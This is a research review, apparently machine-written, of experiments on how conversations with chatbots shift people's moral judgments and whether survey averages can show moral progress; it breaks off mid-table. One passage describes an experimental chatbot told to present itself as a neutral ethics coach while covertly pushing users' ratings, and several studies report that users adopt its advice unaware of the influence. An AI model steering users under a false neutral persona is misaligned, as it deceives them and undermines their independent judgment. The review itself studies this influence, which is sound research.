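# How far, and for how long, conversations with AI shift people's moral attitudes

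## What the experiments measure, and how survey averages come to certify moral progress

Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce fluent and often persuasive replies. Since 2023, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have run experiments on how conversations with chatbots affect people's opinions. Typically, a participant rates a statement, talks with a chatbot for a few minutes and rates the statement again. Some of these experiments concern moral questions, and some followed up with participants weeks or months later. One of them, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), reports changes in moral ratings that outlasted the conversation.

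For decades, survey organisations have asked national samples about moral questions such as divorce, homosexuality and the position of women, and some social scientists treat changes in the average answers as evidence that humanity has improved morally. If chatbots change individual answers, they could in principle change those averages too. Whether they do depends on how far one conversation shifts a person's answers, how much of that shift lasts, how many people have such conversations, and whether the conversations push in the same direction.

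### Attitude, belief, policy preference and behaviour

A moral attitude is a person's evaluation of an act, practice or policy as right, wrong or acceptable, which researchers record as an answer to a question. It is distinct from a factual belief, a policy preference and behaviour. For example, someone who agrees that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms expresses a moral attitude. The belief that pigs on these farms seldom go outdoors is factual, and evidence could settle it. The view that the government should ban cages is a policy preference, which can rest on moral grounds or on others, such as the price of food. Buying or avoiding the meat is behaviour.

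Factual beliefs, moral principles, verdicts on particular issues and conduct can change separately. A person who has always thought needless suffering wrong may learn how factory farms work and change her verdict on meat without changing any moral principle. Another may come to think meat wrong and go on eating it. So a large effect of chatbots on factual beliefs is weak evidence for an equally large effect on moral attitudes, and neither effect is strong evidence of a change in conduct.

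One experiment, which used human teachers rather than chatbots, measured both attitudes and behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to material on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Every student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion group. An earlier summary of the results (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2019) reported that 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, against 29 per cent of the charity group. Campus dining card data showed that the share of purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The researchers had card data for only 476 students and counted only purchases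 of at least $4.99, so the finding about behaviour rests on a minority of the students. In a later paper, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, they extended the work to another 730 students.

### From two ratings to an effect

Suppose a participant rates her agreement with "It is wrong to eat meat from factory farms" from 0 to 100, talks with a chatbot, and rates it again. A change in her rating proves little by itself, since she might have changed her answer anyway. Researchers therefore assign participants to conversations at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start apart from random noise, so a later difference between their answers can count as an effect of the treatment plus some noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

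The comparison group's activity matters. In an active control, its members also talk to a chatbot, but about an unrelated topic. Both groups then spend the same time at the screen and the experience is equally new to both, but they differ in what they talk about.

Many of the experiments use a directive chatbot, meaning one that the experimenter has told to move the user's answer in a set direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, for example, the instructions describe the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and give it the participant's rating of an immoral event on a nine-point scale. They then tell it to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, without stating that aim. At exactly 5, the direction is random. Chatbots in everyday use seldom have such instructions, though they may still lean one way.

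In an invented example, two groups start with an average of 48 on the question about factory farms. After talking with a directive chatbot, the treated group averages 54, while the active control group, which discussed holiday plans, averages 49. The effect is the difference, 5 points. A point here is one unit on the 0–100 scale. When a result is a share of people, a point means one per cent of respondents, and there is no fixed rate for converting between the two kinds of point.

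Comparison with an experiment on a nine-point scale requires a measure that does not depend on the scale. Cohen's *d* is a difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, then

*d* = (54 − 49) / 20 = 0.25.

The value of *d* depends on which standard deviation a paper uses. Some papers divide by the standard deviation of people's changes, which is usually smaller than that of their answers. If first and second answers each have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is 20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 12.6 points, and a 5-point effect has a *d* of 0.40 instead of 0.25.

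Another measure is how many people cross the midpoint. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, 48 per cent of the control group and 58 per cent of the treated group finish above 50, a net difference of about 10 per cent of respondents. It would be fair to describe this result either as one person in ten changing sides or as the average person moving a twentieth of the scale. The share changing sides is so high because the averages lie near the midpoint, where many people need only a small shift to cross it. With a control average of 25 and a treated average of 30, the share above the midpoint would go from 11 to 16 per cent.

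For comparison, Schwitzgebel and colleagues reported a gap of 14 per cent of respondents in opinions about factory-farmed meat. Their test statistic for those opinions implies a *d* of about 0.35, if the two groups were of similar size.

A follow-up repeats the question later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that is still measurable then. If the invented groups are 3 points apart after a month, down from 5, retention is 60 per cent. If they are still 3 points apart at several later measurements, those 3 points look like a residue, a part of the effect that no longer fades. A single follow-up can measure retention but cannot establish a residue, because it cannot show whether the decline has stopped.

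These experiments measure people's answers, which can change even when their attitudes don't. Participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. Someone who remembers her earlier rating may repeat it to be consistent, which hides a real change. Extreme first answers also tend to be followed by less extreme ones without any influence (regression to the mean), which matters especially when a chatbot pushes high ratings down and low ratings up. And if the people the chatbot annoyed drop out before the follow-up, the effect can look more durable than it was.

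An active control corrects for regression to the mean as long as both groups start from similar ratings, because both then regress alike. It does less to correct for participants' wish to please the experimenter, since only the treated group has heard the chatbot argue. The general evidence on this second bias is fairly reassuring. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, an overview of the problem in experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it in replications of five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are robust to it. But a chatbot that argues for one side for several minutes probably reveals more of the experimenter's purpose than a reworded survey question does, so these findings may apply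 only in part.

### Averages as evidence of progress

A moral indicator is an average of many people's moral judgments, usually from repeated surveys, that someone cites as evidence of moral progress. Whoever cites it claims both that the answers changed and that the new answers are better, but a survey can support only the first claim.

The most prominent source is the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. Its researchers place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression, meaning an emphasis on individual autonomy. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), which announced a new version of the map, says that "humanity as a whole is in the middle of an emancipatory moral progression". Leuphana University's *New World Values Survey* (2023), a press release from the university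 of Christian Welzel, one of the survey's coordinators, uses the word "progress" itself. Both attribute the movement to prosperity, education, longer lives and smaller families, but neither explains why secular and self-expressive values are morally better. Defenders of the progress reading argue that such values support democracy and widen the circle of people whom citizens care about, but this is a moral and political argument that the map does not contain.

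The research behind such statements uses a more carefully defined measure. Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015), in *Emancipating Sexuality*, combined each respondent's acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce into an index from 0 to 1 and averaged it by country. The latest averages ranged from .03 in Bangladesh to .80 in Sweden. In fifty societies with surveys on average 17 years apart, the mean change was +.10. Thirty-seven societies rose by more than .05 and five fell by more than .05. Since the standard deviation of the index was .28, the mean rise corresponds to a *d* of about 0.36, roughly the difference that the classes on meat ethics produced between two groups of students. The comparison overstates what the classes achieved, because the rise in the surveys covers whole populations over many years, but it suggests why experimental effects of this size deserve attention.

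Alexander and colleagues call the rise a "moral evolution" and attribute it to widening life opportunities, such as longer lives, more schooling and higher incomes, which promote the new values mainly by weakening religion. They also argue that the close fit between national averages and living conditions shows that the averages measure something real. That argument depends on what causes the change. If acceptance of divorce rises because widely used chatbots favour it, and not because lives have become longer and freer, the average reflects the chatbots' influence rather than people's living conditions.

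Chatbots can have that influence only if their pushes do not cancel out. It depends on the net direction, which is the share of AI conversations that push an attitude one way minus the share that push it the other way. If 60 per cent of conversations about meat push against factory farming and 40 per cent push in its favour, the net direction is 20 per cent against. If the split is even and the pushes are equally strong, the average attitude stays the same, however persuasive each conversation is.

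Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses the history of moral opinion to defend moral realism, the view that some moral beliefs are knowledge of objective facts. He starts from the worldwide spread of liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for the individual and opposition to gratuitous violence. Opinion on slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage moved in the same direction over centuries in nearly every country, and the changes form a coherent outlook. Huemer argues that genetic evolution is too slow to have produced these changes, and that a separate local cause for each would make their common direction a coincidence. He prefers the explanation that people have a fallible ability to recognise moral truths. On this account, a few reformers in each period recognise slightly more than their neighbours and persuade them,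 and later reformers build on those changes.

Huemer infers a change of values from old texts, murder rates, archaeological estimates of deaths in war, the dates on which countries abolished slavery or gave women the vote, and counts of democracies, rather than from opinion polls. Chatbots that shift survey answers today would not change that record. They would be a problem if someone extended his argument to the present, where polls are the most direct evidence of what people think. The argument requires a process that tends towards the truth, which can include persuasion, since Huemer's reformers persuade. It also requires that convergence have no simpler explanation. Antirealists already argue that the changes were never independent, because reform movements borrowed each other's arguments and countries imitated and pressed each other. A few chatbots talking with people everywhere would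 be another common cause.

The surveys show little convergence. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) measured how far apart national averages lay on 40 World Values Survey questions, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread grew on 27 of the questions, and by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable. The main divide opened between high-income Western countries and the rest of the world, although the spread levelled off in later rounds on the questions that diverged most. These results count against citing the surveys as evidence that the world is coming to agree. They don't contradict the rise that Alexander and colleagues found, because an overall average can go up while countries drift apart, and forty years is a short period compared with the centuries in Huemer's argument.

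AI researchers have meanwhile proposed to build the course of moral change into AI systems themselves. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, fear that language models will reinforce present-day values in their users, errors included, and so lock them in. As a remedy they want models to learn from history how values develop. They trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, as stand-ins for the people of the time, and used a battery of 5,104 questions to give every model a position on 19 dimensions of value. In one of their tests an AI system receives the preferences of successive centuries and must anticipate later ones. Its score is

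*U* = Σₙ Σₘ max₍ₖ ≥ ₘ₎ ⟨φ(ŝₖ), φ(θₙ)⟩,

where φ(θₙ) is the system's position at step *n*, φ(ŝₖ) is the position of the model for century *k*, and the angle brackets stand for their similarity. For each century *m* the formula takes the best match with that century or any later one. A close match with the final century can therefore count for every *m*, and a match with an early century only for a few. A further test simulates influence on people: the researchers train the stand-in for humans on the AI system's output and score how close it comes to the values of later centuries.

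Qiu and colleagues label these scores a "measure of progress". They also describe their approach as value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of progress, and they do take the target from history rather than from a list of approved values. But this makes later values count as better by definition, so a century that went morally wrong would serve as a target just like one that improved. The researchers also say that their stand-ins have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The texts end in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so the target predates the mass use of chatbots. An edition with newer texts might score AI systems by their closeness to opinions that AI systems had helped to form.

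A survey average can show that opinion moved, but neither the average nor the individual answers behind it show why, or whether the change was an improvement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can weaken people's hold on their own beliefs and values, had to consider how people's views changed. Under its coding rules, a conversation does not count as distorting a user's values if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically her own, even when her position has changed. A survey would record the same move from 40 to 60 on the wrongness of factory farming for someone who had reflected in this way and for someone who was swayed because the chatbot sounded sure of itself.

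## ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran the first experiment on whether its moral advice changes people's judgments. The experiment, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), used the trolley problem. Earlier experiments had found that people readily follow moral recommendations from algorithms that give no arguments. ChatGPT could argue for its advice, which might make people more willing to follow it, or less willing if the arguments seemed shallow.

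In the "switch" version of the problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, tend to accept both. Kantian ethics forbids using a person merely as a means, which clearly rules out pushing the stranger, but it is less clear whether it rules out diverting the trolley.

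The researchers first asked ChatGPT, in several wordings and in a new conversation each time, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each for the experiment. They don't report how often ChatGPT took each side. In a preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel and colleagues describe its choice of side as random, but they had also changed the wording, which may have determined the answer. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain describes the inconsistency as a result of the wording.

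### How far the advice moved people

A week later, 1,851 US residents each read one of the two dilemmas with a screenshot of one of the six answers, and judged whether the sacrifice was right. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". The others read the same text attributed only to a moral advisor.

In the bridge dilemma, 63 per cent of people judged the push right when ChatGPT had advised in favour of it, compared with 25 per cent when ChatGPT had advised against it. When the advice was labelled as coming from the moral advisor, the shares were 72 and 17 per cent. Under either label, most people sided with the advice they received. The advice also moved judgments about the switch, but less. Krügel and colleagues report test statistics for that dilemma that imply a gap of roughly 25 percentage points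 under either label, given about 95 people in each group.

The researchers conclude that it hardly mattered whether people knew that the advice came from a chatbot. That seems right for the switch dilemma. In the bridge dilemma, the gap was 38 percentage points when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 55 when it was attributed to the moral advisor, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot may have weakened its effect somewhat, but the sample was too small to establish this.

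These gaps are also larger than the effect of advice compared with no advice, because they separate people who were advised in opposite directions. If nobody reacted against the advice, the 38-point gap with ChatGPT means that its advice changed the judgment of about 19 per cent of people, averaged across the two groups. Because every group received advice, the experiment can't show whether advice for the push or advice against it had the larger effect.

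I would be more cautious still because of who counted.

The analysis covers only the 767 participants (41 per cent) who could afterwards identify both their advisor and the advice. Krügel and colleagues preregistered this rule before collecting data, so they did not choose it to suit the results. But the rule excludes people after they were randomly assigned, so the remaining groups may differ in more than the advice they read. It also leaves out everyone who paid little attention. If the advice had no influence on them, the 38-point gap would shrink to about 16 points in the full sample.

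### Whether people noticed the influence

The researchers then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80 per cent said yes. Because there were only two possible judgments, the researchers could infer from each answer what the person thought they would have judged without advice. These hypothetical judgments still followed the advice in both dilemmas and under both labels (*p* < 0.01 in each of the four comparisons), whereas they would have been similar whichever advice people had read if people could discount its influence. The effect was clearly smaller than in the actual judgments only for the moral advisor in the bridge dilemma. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence and adopt the chatbot's stance as their own.

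Participants had less confidence in others than in themselves. Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

The figure of 80 per cent proves less than it seems to, because one person in five admitted that the advice had made a difference, which is close to the share that ChatGPT must have moved in the bridge dilemma. The stronger evidence is that subtracting the admitted influence mostly left the effect in place. This is puzzling, because it means that among the people who said they would have judged differently, about as many had gone against the advice as had followed it. Some of them may have answered carelessly. Other participants may have wanted to appear consistent with the judgment they had just given. The test shows that people's own reports cannot be used to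 remove the influence, but it is weaker evidence that they were sincerely unaware of it.

This causes a problem for a later experiment in Japan. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) examined which people advice influences most. Participants counted as influenced if their answer differed from the one they said they would have given without advice. By this measure, people who generally find decisions difficult were more easily influenced, while trust in AI made no difference. But the measure misses anyone who was influenced and didn't report it.

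### A replication with a baseline

Ikeda's main contribution was a comparison with people who received no advice. Among 111 Japanese participants in this group, 50.5 per cent approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5 per cent approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four tasks, two of which were the trolley dilemmas. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, wrote the advice, and Ikeda chose texts for the two sides that eight students had rated equally persuasive.

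Advice moved judgments about the switch in both directions, whether Ikeda attributed it to ChatGPT or to an expert in morality. It had no detectable effect on judgments about the bridge (*p* = 0.306), where the American experiment had found its largest effect. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may do little to overcome the negative feelings that pushing someone arouses, and that such feelings may matter more to persuasion in Japan. But the experiments also differed in language, in the advice and in how they handled inattentive participants, so culture is only one possible explanation. The baseline is also imperfect because the group without advice answered a separate survey about three weeks earlier, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two surveys.

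In an interview about the first experiment, Ostermaier described a "hunch" that people are easier to influence when they are more uncertain (Jørgensen, 2023, *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*). The Japanese results fit this loosely, since advice worked where opinion was evenly divided. But an even split doesn't show that individuals are uncertain, because half could be firmly on each side.

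Wolff's four-study dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), again found that advice from AI and humans had similar effects. Across nine sacrificial dilemmas, though, advice to respect moral rules influenced people, while utilitarian advice hardly did. The American result for the bridge dilemma therefore doesn't generalise simply, even to other dilemmas of the same type.

### Advice without reasons

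Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether ChatGPT's advice persuades through its arguments in a preregistered follow-up, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). In May 2023, 1,269 participants read about a single sacrificial dilemma. The researchers varied whether the advice came from ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and whether it included a short argument or only a recommendation. People accepted advice from either source no more readily when it came with reasons.

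The researchers infer that neither the quality of the argument nor the authority of the source explains the advice's influence. In *Justification optional*, the 2026 journal version, they suggest that advice might offer "an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma". Both options in a trolley problem are bad, and a recommendation spares people the effort and discomfort of choosing between them. On this account, chatbots aggravate an existing problem by making advice available on almost any question. The journal version is more cautious than the preprint. Its title claims only that the advice "can still influence" judgments, while the preprint's title said that it "drives" them.

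If the explanation is correct, the experiments may have recorded very little moral change. Someone who takes the recommendation as a way out of the dilemma has answered one question differently, but she may not have changed her mind about whether it is wrong to use a person as a means. We would then have little reason to expect her to answer a related case differently, or to give the same answer a month later, and the experiments didn't test either.

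Other explanations fit the follow-up equally well. People may treat a recommendation as evidence that one answer is better. They may supply the missing argument themselves, which is easy when the argument is that five lives outweigh one. Or they may take the advice as a hint about the answer the experimenter expects. The trolley problem also gives people all the relevant facts, so an advisor has no information to add. Reasons may matter more in disputes about policy, where a chatbot can tell people things they didn't know.

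*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) came closer to separating these explanations. It used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a person promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants indicated what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the considerate one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the advice.

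In the first study, with 189 participants in the UK, answers differed by about 13 to 15 points depending on whether the advice was selfish or considerate. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. In the second study, 490 participants first answered a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave half of them useful answers and the rest nonsense, such as dealing with lazy teammates through interpretive dance and potted plants. Those who got nonsense thought much less of the chatbot, but its later advice on the dilemma moved them as much as it moved the others. The effects were larger than in the first study, partly because the researchers had picked two dilemmas on which the advice had already worked.

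The third study gave all 663 participants selfish advice, with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. Advice without reasons, padded to the same length by restating the dilemma, moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction. The reported averages imply that advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points. The difference was not significant, but good reasons may have had an extra effect that the study was too small to detect. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Regression to the mean might explain part of the shift in the group given no reasons, but not the 14-point gap between that group and the one given absurd reasons, because both groups' initial answers were similar.

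Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough, and check it only for obvious faults. This counts against the simplest version of the escape explanation, in which any recommendation would do. A weaker version is still possible, since a recommendation based on resentful laptops gives people little excuse. The study also supports the finding about awareness, and its method is better because participants answered before they saw the advice. Most said that the advice had not affected their answer, although the averages had moved. Those who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, but did not change their answers significantly more.

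### How long it might last, and what current models advise

Neither trolley experiment questioned participants again later. Participants read one fixed message about one hypothetical case and could not reply to it. Landes and colleagues, who did not follow up either, expect that the effects they found may be short-lived because people responded to superficial cues. The closest evidence comes from *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisors in military ethics. The robots' advice shifted choices temporarily, and people often moved back towards their first preference when they heard a different recommendation. The study does not show how quickly the effect fades when nothing contradicts the advice.

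The advice in these experiments also came from models released before 2025. Ikeda used GPT-4, and Landes and colleagues used GPT-4o. No one seems to have repeated the original experiment with advice from a 2025 or 2026 model, but researchers have put the dilemmas to newer models without human participants. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) report that more capable versions of ChatGPT give decidedly more utilitarian answers to both dilemmas. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models all judged it permissible to divert the trolley, and all described their reasoning as utilitarian.

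The wording of the questions may partly explain this agreement. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which repeats the test by Pfeffer and colleagues with reworded prompts, notes that a question beginning "You know the Trolley Problem" may prompt a trained default answer instead of reasoning about the case. Wording also affects the models' advice on other dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports on a study in which models including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama favoured inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical.

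If ChatGPT took each side of the trolley problem equally often in December 2022, its advice favored neither side overall. Models that mostly recommend the same answer could shift opinion toward it across many users, even if they influenced each user less.

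## Chatbots that argue from rules or from consequences

In April 2026, Lyu, Kim, Luan and Choi reported two studies that exposed people to much more moral argument than the trolley experiments had. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that always argued from the same moral outlook, and in one study they answered the dilemmas again two weeks later. The researchers conclude that the chatbots changed people's moral inclinations, that most of the change lasted, and that it spread to opinions about policies the chatbots had never discussed. The evidence for an immediate change is good, but the evidence that it spread to opinions about policies is much weaker.

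One chatbot was deontological and the other utilitarian. In deontology, the morality of an act depends on what kind of act it is, so harming someone is wrong even if it prevents greater harm. Kantian ethics is the best-known example. In utilitarianism, harming one person is acceptable if others benefit enough. Psychologists use a starker version of deontology than the philosophical one, since many philosophers who call themselves deontologists would let consequences count for something.

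Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o and needed instructions to keep to one outlook. According to *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, GPT-4o without such instructions gives utilitarian answers to the trolley problem 99 per cent of the time when asked whether the act is "morally permissible", but tends to refuse when the question begins "Should I". The experiments therefore tested how a chatbot with a fixed outlook can affect people, which may differ from how GPT-4o affected its ordinary users.

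### How twenty answers become two scores

Someone who refuses to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people on a track may object strongly to harming people, or may care little about saving the five. Counting refusals cannot distinguish these two reasons. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) therefore uses process dissociation, a method from memory research, to score each person separately on utilitarian inclination (U) and deontological inclination (D).

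The method needs two versions of every dilemma. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, give the example of a driver who is going too fast to brake when a mother carrying a child falls in front of the car. The driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. In this incongruent version, the outlooks conflict because swerving harms someone but saves two people. In the congruent version, a group of children is standing where the old lady was, so swerving does more harm than it prevents and both outlooks reject it.

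The model behind the scores assumes that one of the two inclinations may decide an answer. With probability U, concern for consequences decides it, and the person rejects the harm in a congruent case and accepts it in an incongruent one. Otherwise, with probability D, her objection to harm decides it, and she rejects the harm in either version. If neither inclination decides, she accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

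P(reject harm in congruent cases) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm in incongruent cases) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U leaves D:

U = P(reject harm in congruent cases) − P(reject harm in incongruent cases)

D = P(reject harm in incongruent cases) / (1 − U)

Suppose a participant rejects the harm in 9 of 10 congruent cases and 5 of 10 incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Another participant rejects the harm in 5 of 10 cases of each kind, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 0.5. The two would look the same on the bridge problem and others like it, because each rejects half of the useful sacrifices. With process dissociation, we can see that only the first takes into account what the harm achieves.

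D can't be calculated when U is 1, because the formula gives 0 / 0. U is 1 when someone rejects the harm in all ten congruent cases and accepts it in all ten incongruent ones. Every answer then matches the consequences, so the answers can't be used to measure a separate objection to harm. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such participant from their first study and four from their second. These may have included people whom the utilitarian chatbot had completely persuaded, in which case excluding them made its measured effect slightly too small.

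D also gives odd results when U is just below 1, the value at which D is undefined. A person who rejects the harm in all the congruent cases but in only one of ten incongruent cases has a U of 0.9 and a D of 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. This is the highest possible deontological score, even though she accepts nine of the ten useful sacrifices.

More importantly, D can stay the same while people become much readier to accept harm. Suppose someone rejects 8 congruent and 4 incongruent harms before talking to the utilitarian chatbot, and 9 and 2 afterwards. Her U rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but her D is 0.67 both times, even though she now rejects only half as many incongruent harms. So a finding of unchanged deontological inclination doesn't mean that people still refused to do harm as often as before.

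The scores are noisy too. When psychologists gave nine of the ten standard pairs of dilemmas to 1,010 people, scores on one half of the pairs poorly predicted scores on the other half. The estimated reliability was 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 is perfect consistency. About a quarter of the participants accepted torture to prevent a bombing that would only vandalise property, which suggests that some of them did not read the case as its designers intended. A chatbot that cleared up such a misreading would change a person's score without changing her values. Noise in individual scores largely averages out when researchers compare groups, but matters more when they use the scores to predict each person's other opinions.

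### The shift and what remained of it

In Study 1, 160 people recruited online first judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and then judged whether the described act was appropriate. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The analysis covers the 124 people who completed all three waves and met the other criteria. Based on the reported totals, each had about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, or two to three per dilemma.

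The researchers express both scores in standard deviations around an average of roughly zero, which is why some are negative.

| Inclination | Chatbot | Before | During the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

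The groups started out almost alike. During the conversations, the gap between them was *d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, about 59 and 74 per cent of their earlier size. Measured as the difference between average scores, the utilitarian gap fell only from 0.94 to 0.77, so 82 per cent of it remained. The fall in *d* was larger because the answers had also become more spread out.

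Lyu and colleagues say that the deontological inclination regressed slightly and the utilitarian one remained stable, but with about 60 people in each group, the evidence for this contrast is thin. The 95 per cent interval for the gap between the groups at follow-up runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the deontological score and from 0.4 to 1.1 for the utilitarian score. Part of the fall in the deontological gap came from people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot, who ended up slightly more deontological than they had been at the start.

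Both groups talked to a chatbot, so these gaps combine the effects of two opposite influences, as in the trolley experiments. Study 2 added a group that judged the dilemmas without one. It recruited 300 Americans for a single session each and kept 274 after exclusions. Compared with people who answered alone, those who talked with the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77) and lower on utilitarian inclination (*d* = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67) but made no significant difference to the deontological score (*d* = −0.10). Because of how that score is calculated, refusals to do harm could still have fallen by a large amount.

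This is good evidence that the chatbots influenced the answers. Without an active control, the treated groups spent longer on the task and probably thought harder about it, but extra thought alone could hardly raise utilitarian scores in one group and lower them in the other. The test statistics imply final groups of 92 for the deontological chatbot, 85 for the utilitarian chatbot and 97 for the control. If each group began with the planned 100, the utilitarian group lost 15 people and the control group only 3. Most exclusions were for failing an attention check, and such uneven losses could make the groups less comparable.

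The deontological chatbot's effect also differed between the two studies. In Study 2, its users scored 0.60 lower on utilitarian inclination than the control group, whereas in Study 1 its users fell only 0.16 below their own starting point. Going through the dilemmas a second time may make people more utilitarian, which would have hidden part of the deontological chatbot's effect in Study 1 and exaggerated the rise in the utilitarian group. The mismatch may also have another cause, since the studies used different participants and standardised their scores separately. Study 1 had no group that judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot, which would have shown whether repetition matters.

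### Whether people internalised the arguments

The researchers take the two-week results as a sign of "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". In social psychology, internalisation means accepting a view because it fits with one's own values, while compliance means going along with it only while there is pressure to do so. The follow-up is evidence against pure compliance, since participants answered alone, two weeks after the chatbot had made its case, and the two groups still answered differently. Drift over time can't explain that difference, because it would have affected both groups alike.

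Yet at the follow-up participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had already discussed. A participant might accept swerving into the old lady because she has come to care more about consequences, because she remembers concluding that two lives outweigh one in that case, or because she wants to be consistent with her earlier answer. Only the first reason would be likely to change how she judges an unfamiliar case. Process dissociation cannot distinguish between these reasons, because it only counts verdicts. Two or three exchanges per dilemma gave participants plenty to remember, and the study included no undiscussed dilemmas for comparison.

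So Study 1 supports lasting changes in people's verdicts on the cases they discussed, but it does not establish a change in moral outlook. Still, if millions of people discussed abortion with chatbots and later answered a survey question about it, the average answer could move even if nobody's general principles had changed. Discussing runaway trolleys could affect answers about abortion only if the change carried over from one topic to the other.

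The analysis also leaves out the 34 of 160 recruits (21 per cent) who did not complete all three waves. Their absence may make the effect look more durable than it was, but it probably does not account for the whole result. Even if none of them had shown any effect, the follow-up gaps would still be about 0.41 and 0.57, assuming the spread of answers stayed the same. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is the closest comparison because its follow-up also came after two weeks.

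### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues have a second argument that the change was deep. In Study 2, after the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, both from 1 to 7. The researchers expected the deontological chatbot to make people more wary of new policies, because actively endorsing a change can feel like taking part in a wrong in a way that leaving things as they are does not. They expected no consistent effect from the utilitarian chatbot, since people who judge by consequences can still disagree about what those will be.

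They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits a possible effect into steps. The first step is the chatbot's effect on moral inclination. The second is the relation between moral inclination and policy opinion among people in the same group. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect, the part of the chatbot's influence on policy opinions that is supposed to run through moral inclination. These are the indirect effects of the deontological chatbot through deontological inclination, in units of the seven-point scales:

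| Policy | Agreement | Intention to vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice on abortion | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| Mandatory vaccination | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Compulsory organ donation | −0.43 | −0.36 |
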